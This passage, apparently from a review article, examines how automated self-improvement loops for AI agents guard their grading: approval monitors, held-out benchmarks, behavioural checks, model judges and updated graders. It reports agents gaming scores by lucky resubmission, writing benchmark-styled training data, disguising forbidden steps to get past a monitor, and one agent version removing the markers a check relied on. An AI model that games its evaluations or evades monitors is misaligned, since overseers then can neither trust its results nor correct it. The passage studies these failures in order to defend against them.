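As in that experiment, the definition counts some honest work as reward hacking. Suppose a correct kernel makes one layer three times as fast, but that layer takes up only a tenth of the training time. Training then runs only about 7% faster, and the kernel counts as reward hacking. An agent that never sped anything up would have a reward hacking rate of 0%, so the rate has to be read together with the speedups.

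The change may still be real. The final agent adds a fixed instruction to its prompts that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. Selection on private scores could favour such an instruction, which might well carry over to kernels. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrite lowered the rate.

### A repaired grader and an inconclusive test

One task in AIDE² had a faulty private scoring script. If a solution failed a single test case, the script crashed on all of them. The final agent's code contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

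The patch seems legitimate, but it also shows that the agent's code could change how the private scoring ran. Fewer crashes mean a higher grade, so the loop would have favored a patch that hid failures just as it favored this one. A stricter design would have let the agent report the fault and left the repair to someone outside the loop, who could then have regraded the incumbent with the repaired script.

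Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a better research agent is a better proposer, which the loop would need to speed itself up. They used the agent from step 47 as the proposer in three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's own agent in three others. All six runs started from the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs with the step-47 proposer came close to their final level after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive with three runs each.

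All five authors work at Weco, which, according to AI Engineer, offers tools for running this kind of automated search and raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. The company benefits if such loops look effective, and the human-built baseline is its own product. To its credit, the paper reports the inconclusive test and the selection rule that had no effect.

### Approval before training and a separate evaluator

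Anthropic's automated researchers, from August 2026, work behind stricter barriers. Their loop looks for ways to train small language models, so it changes weights rather than an agent's artifacts, but it faces the same problem of crediting gains. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to reduce, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattering agreement with the user, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results.

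Every method goes through the same steps.

1. The agent writes a short paper that describes the method and contains no results. The system freezes the text, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning afterwards.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data in any form or copy answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
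3. Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the code needs approval again, and the evaluator refuses to score anything unapproved.
4. The code trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model. The agent receives a score for each benchmark used in the search, and a pass or fail on general abilities.

The held-out test data belongs to a different user account, and the operating system denies the agents access to it. The briefing doesn't name the held-out benchmark either.

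The agents also submit a trained model, not a list of predictions. In Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong experiment, agents used the scores they received to work out the labels of individual test examples. That is much harder when an agent can only change the model as a whole.

File permissions can't hide everything, because most of the benchmarks in the search are public and the agents can look them up by name on the web. The monitor is the only safeguard against an agent writing training data in the style of a benchmark.

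### One benchmark or several

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that an agent can overfit a benchmark without ever seeing the test examples, although they write that it can't. For prompt injection, they gave one team the score of a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, then tested the team's best method on three others. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed.

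| Benchmark | Used in the search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | no | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | no | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | no | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, but the last row doesn't fit that conclusion. The method did almost as well on InjecAgent, which has a different format and tests agents that use tools. InjecAgent is also the benchmark the main study holds out for prompt injection. If it had been the only check, the method would have seemed to work in general.

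A larger repeat on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request) gave a clearer result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Each team's winning method had almost no effect on three benchmarks the team had not used, where the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

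The easiest way to score well on a jailbreak benchmark is to refuse everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted ones. With the worst rejected method, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

In the main study, each search used three to five benchmarks and combined them with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks with gaps closed of c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score is

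(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3).

A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 55%, but its geometric mean is 32%. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero. A trick that works on only one benchmark therefore gets a low score.

These searches closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. The improvement persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

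Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

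Using several benchmarks doesn't help against a flaw they all share. The held-out test for power seeking uses unseen games from a benchmark that the search also used, and the one for privacy uses another part of the same benchmark as the search. If such a benchmark's scoring has a fault, a method that exploits it would pass the held-out test too.

Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may also bring little further improvement in how models behave in conversation. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and had another model probe the trained models in conversation, rating them from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. Four methods per fault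 are too few to show whether the benefit levels off or only grows more slowly.

### The cheating that the monitors found

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' logs in pieces, including their written reasoning, and rated each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole log to confirm. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. They counted attempts whether or not they worked, and some attempts fell into more than one group.

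- In 26 runs, the agent submitted the same method again and hoped for a luckier score. One agent's reasoning called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In eight, it disguised a forbidden step to get past the monitor.

Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None of the attempts was among the methods the study reports.

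The rate covers only the attempts the monitors caught, and it is unknown how many they missed. If they caught half of all attempts, the true rate would be about 5%, and if they caught a tenth, it would be 24%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intention to cheat, but it says future models might not.

Banning identical resubmissions also solves only part of the problem. An agent can still change one setting slightly and submit again, which gives it another chance at a higher score from noise alone.

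### Limits that the winning methods use up

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, so the evaluator also tests three general abilities: multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU, 300 questions), school mathematics (GSM8K, 200 problems) and following precise instructions (IFEval, 200 prompts). It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a score can drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator rejects the method.

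The methods that passed still lost some capability. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The method against reward hacking lost 10 points on mathematics. Flagging a drop only when two intervals don't overlap is more lenient than testing the difference directly. On 200 prompts, the standard error of a difference is at most 5 points, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would have flagged a 12-point drop. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points, for example, would have rejected all five methods. The report's PDF says the methods preserve general capability. In the web version, Chen and colleagues write "largely preserving", which is closer to the results but still generous.

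Another experiment from the same report used a more precise measurement, which allowed a much tighter limit. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in GLM-4-32B, a much larger model, and each version went through 548 test conversations. The loop rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. It rejected 73 of 340 versions, 69 of which had failed this check. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused much too readily. The best version that passed scored 21.6.

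That version only just passed. On a 1-to-10 scale for excessive refusal, the lower end of its interval was 1.024, exactly the limit. In a similar run with a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. A search that selects for the score tends to end up close to any limit that constrains it, so the winner will probably lose about as much as the limit allows. That loss was a barely measurable rise in refusals in these two runs, but up to 12 points of instruction-following in the main study.

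## Behavioural checks, model judges and graders that are updated

Barriers around a grader protect the score but don't make it more informative. An agent may work on a task for an hour and receive only a pass or a fail. Designers have tried to learn more from each run by measuring what the agent does during it, having a language model read the logs, and improving the grader during the search. But any signal that an improvement loop selects on becomes another score that can rise without the agent getting better.

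### Checks of intermediate behaviour

Zeng and colleagues tested one such signal in a preliminary analysis. When an agent runs a command to check its work, the output may hide a failure, for example if the command discards error messages. They measured the share of checking commands whose output would reveal a failure. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the variance of this share between repeated runs was 13 to 57 times lower than that of the pass-or-fail result.

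That comparison makes the check look better than it is. A share averaged over many commands naturally varies less than a single yes or no, and the difference is a factor of about four to eight in standard deviations. The result of a useful check must also differ between good and bad versions by more than its noise. The length of a prompt, for example, has no noise but doesn't show whether the agent is any good.

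Another check in the same analysis measures how often an agent runs a test straight after changing a file. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the improvement method AHE lowered this rate by 18 points, more than four standard errors, but the success rate did not detectably change. Either the check picked up harm that the success rate was too noisy to show, or these tests made little difference to the result. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend such checks for diagnosis but not for selection, because an agent that passes more checks may not solve more tasks. A loop that selected agents on this rate could raise it by instructing them to run a trivial test after every edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's check for invented tool use was also behavioural, and version 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

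### Testing an edit on the behaviour it should change

Behavioural evidence can also help determine where to test an edit and whether the edit caused a change. As with predicted fixes, the effect of an edit that helps with a few tasks is easier to detect on those tasks than in an average over all tasks.

HarnessLens, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, describe, works this way.

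1. The starting agent attempts 30 training tasks twice. A model reads the logs and proposes edits, each linked to a behaviour and to the logs that show it.
2. The loop applies one edit to a copy of the agent and checks that the change actually reaches the model. An edit to a file that the agent never loads therefore can't get credit.
3. A model picks at least five tasks. Some failed because of the behaviour, and others succeeded but might break.
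4. The loop compares both versions on these tasks. One model compares the logs without seeing the edit, and another then sees the edit and judges whether it caused the differences.
5. If the edit caused an improvement and no regression, both versions attempt a second batch, mostly of new tasks. The loop accepts the edit only if the evidence holds up and the average rises.

The first comparison can reuse the starting agent's stored results, so a task that agent failed by bad luck can look like a recovery when the new version passes it. The second batch removes this bias by running both versions again. But with five tasks, one lucky run is enough to raise the average, so the check still depends heavily on the model that judges the cause.

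With five tasks per batch, checking the first edit takes 30 agent runs and 17 other steps, mostly model calls. Running both versions twice on all 30 tasks would take 120 runs. Xu and colleagues cap a whole search at 200 units, where a unit is one agent run or one model session. The competing methods were allowed 300, 660 and 4,800 agent runs. But one of the paper's examples doesn't fit the cap, because the search accepted four edits, which would take at least 278 units by the paper's formula for counting units.

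Xu and colleagues tested HarnessLens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on customer service for a shop and a bank, command-line tasks, and database questions. The table shows average success rates on the test tasks. HarnessFix was the strongest competing method.

| Harness | Starting agent | HarnessFix | HarnessLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 41.8% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| Codex | 40.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Pi | 45.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |

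The paper reports gains of 7.6% to 13.6% relative to the starting scores, or 3.1 to 5.7 percentage points. HarnessLens returned the starting agent unchanged in five of the twelve combinations of harness and benchmark, and its agent scored higher in the other seven. If the edits had no effect, all seven changed agents would score higher about once in 128 tries, so some of the improvement is probably real. The lead over HarnessFix is small enough to be noise, since each task was run only once.

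It is less clear which part of the method helped. When Xu and colleagues replaced the chosen tasks with fixed or random ones, almost all the gains disappeared. But those versions used ten tasks per batch, so the budget covered only one complete check, while the full method tried five or six edits in the same searches. They also tested a simpler rule on 19 recorded decisions, accepting any edit that raised the score on its first batch. This rule would have accepted ten edits, while HarnessLens accepted five. One edit that HarnessLens rejected had gained 50 points on its batch, but the model couldn't trace any improvement to it. Nobody ran the agents that the simpler rule would have produced, so the comparison doesn't show which rule was right.

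Zeng and colleagues reran HarnessLens on three other benchmarks with three models. It returned the starting agent in 47 of 71 runs, and average changes ranged from −1.1 to +3.2 points. On ALFWorld, other methods had made large gains by lengthening the agent's history, but HarnessLens could edit only instructions, skills and tool descriptions. Xu and colleagues also found that the method needs many tasks to share a weakness, such as mistakes in database queries for the highest or lowest value. On the more varied command-line tasks, it left two of the three harnesses unchanged.

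### Model judges as selectors

A language model that reads a whole log could in principle recognise a good method in a run that failed by bad luck. Zeng and colleagues tested this on their pool of 100 skills with three kinds of judge. They gave the judges one log per skill and task, without stating whether the run had succeeded.

| Judge | Picks the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Scores one log at a time | 45.4% ± 4.5 |
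| Compares two logs, in both orders | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| Lists errors and their causes, then estimates the chance of success | 46.9% ± 3.5 |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors add to the noise of the run. If ε is the noise of the run and η is the judge's own error, the judged score of a version with true quality Y is

J = Y + ε + η,

and if the two errors are independent, their variances add up. With a standard deviation of 4 points for the run and 3 for the judge, the total is 5. Judging the same log many times can bring it down to 4 at best.

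A judge could still be useful under this formula if it recognised sound work in an unlucky run, because that would reduce ε itself. These judges apparently couldn't, but they all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model that ran the skills, so a stronger judge might do better.

Model judges have done better on easier questions. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), which compares the answers of data-analysis agents with known correct ones, a model recognised 70 of 72 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model graded written reviews against a list of criteria, and a loop used the failed criteria as feedback to rewrite a vague skill. A different model then graded new reviews, and the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, against 0.78 for a skill written by experts. The vague skill had obvious room for improvement, whereas the judges in Zeng and colleagues' experiment had to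 detect small differences between skills from single runs, without known answers or a list of criteria.

A critic can also help an agent without choosing between versions of it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work across seven models. Extra instructions and reminders gave modest average gains on programming benchmarks, while the results supported review by an independent model. Such a reviewer only has to find a mistake the agent can still fix, whereas choosing between versions requires predicting which will do better on future tasks.

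### Why a loop might change its grader

Even a good judge can lose its value as a loop selects for its approval. For example, the model that checked AlphaEvolve's experiments for loopholes caught common ones but missed new ones. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a loop improved an agent that writes scientific papers while the model reviewing them stayed fixed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the agent, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish one version of the agent from another, whether the papers were excellent or just suited the reviewer.

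Replacing the reviewer during the search solves that problem but makes scores hard to compare. If the old reviewer accepts 60% of version A's papers and a stricter new one accepts 50% of version B's, version B may still be better. The reviewer can also become more lenient, because a loop that keeps whatever raises its agents' scores will favour a reviewer that accepts more papers.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) tries to avoid both problems. It is named after the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with each other. RQGM uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's (HGM's) search, but each version contains both agents that do a task and graders that judge the results. The search proceeds in periods.

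1. The system freezes one grader, which scores all agents until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new graders. The system tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, the grader with the best result on the anchor takes over. The old grader stays if there is a tie.
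4. If the grader changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents, their outputs, and scores from other sources, such as software tests.

The anchor protects against leniency because a grader gets no credit for raising an agent's score. The system also estimates each grader's accuracy cautiously, using the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) for s right and f wrong answers. If the current grader has 70 right answers out of 100, its estimate is about 62%. A challenger with 8 right out of 10 gets only 53%, so the current grader stays.

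The rule for replacing a grader protects against challengers that have had few tests, but after 100 tests each, a challenger with 71 right answers would replace a grader with 70. This is weaker than Iacob and colleagues' description in a blog post, which says that a challenger takes over only when they are fairly sure that it is better. The search also uses the same anchor at every checkpoint, so its graders can overfit to it, as agents do to any reused test set.

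### Scoring old versions again

RQGM compares versions from different periods by giving their stored outputs to the new grader. In the example above, the new reviewer might accept only 35% of version A's old papers, which would mean that version B, at 50%, had improved. The agent doesn't have to write its papers again, so the only extra work is the grading.

The amount of regrading could still become very large if the grader changed often. Iacob and colleagues therefore place the checkpoints after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With their usual budget of 12,288 evaluations, rescoring everything at every checkpoint would take at most 16,383 extra gradings, compared with about 75 million if it were done after every evaluation. The system avoids further grading by rescoring an old version only when the search returns to it, so some old versions never get a score from the new grader.

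Deleting the old scores also affects the search. In a control run that kept them, a new grader hardly changed the ranking of the versions, and replacements eventually stopped because outdated results dominated the totals.

### Whether the changing graders helped

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming jobs, RQGM added a code reviewer to the usual software tests. Its best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search with fixed grading, a lead of only two tasks. The full RQGM search used 14% more tokens than the fixed search. On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises, RQGM scored 71.7% and the fixed search 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, but RQGM found its agent with fewer tokens.

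The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The table shows how often the reviewers accepted the agents' code during the search, excluding the one it started with.

| Reviewer | Accepts code that passes the tests | Accepts code that fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier reviewers | 89–100% | 82–100% |
| Final reviewer | 35% | 21% |

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Only three of the eleven replacements came before the search created its best programming agent, so the reviewer at that time was still lenient. The gain may have come from luck or from edits to code that the programming agent and the reviewer shared. Such edits made up 83% of the accepted code changes. A better score on the anchor also did not guarantee better judgement of the agents' actual work, and even the final reviewer rejected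 most of the correct code.

Paper writing has no software tests, so the search depended entirely on the reviewer. Four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by an RQGM writer and 21.8% of those by a writer from the fixed search, at similar cost. Excluding RQGM's own reviewer, which was one of the four, the rates were 42.0% and 25.7%. The improvement is too large to be noise, but no human experts judged the papers, so it could reflect a style that models score highly.

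On mathematical proofs, which system scored higher depended on whether RQGM's own grader was on the panel. With that grader included, RQGM's best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 points on 20 problems, ahead of a system designed by people, which averaged 4.07. Without it, RQGM's agent averaged 4.03 and the other system 4.08.

### What the anchor can't correct

Iacob and colleagues warn that graders can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to the judgements it already contains. *DUET* (2026) and *Verify by Doing* (2026) also develop agents and their evaluation together, the second without external feedback. Without any outside labels, nothing would show that a grader had become too lenient.

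RQGM's reviewers had a bias that the anchor didn't cover. The anchor contained only papers by people, and a reviewer from the fixed search accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The new score was

½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the collected papers rejected.

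A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 0.5. But the formula treats every collected paper as bad, although some may deserve acceptance.

The search then selected a reviewer that accepted 29% to 31% of machine-written papers and 32% of human ones. This nearly removed the difference in acceptance rates, but half of the human papers had originally been accepted, so the reviewer was now too strict. It judged 80% of the human papers correctly, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed search.
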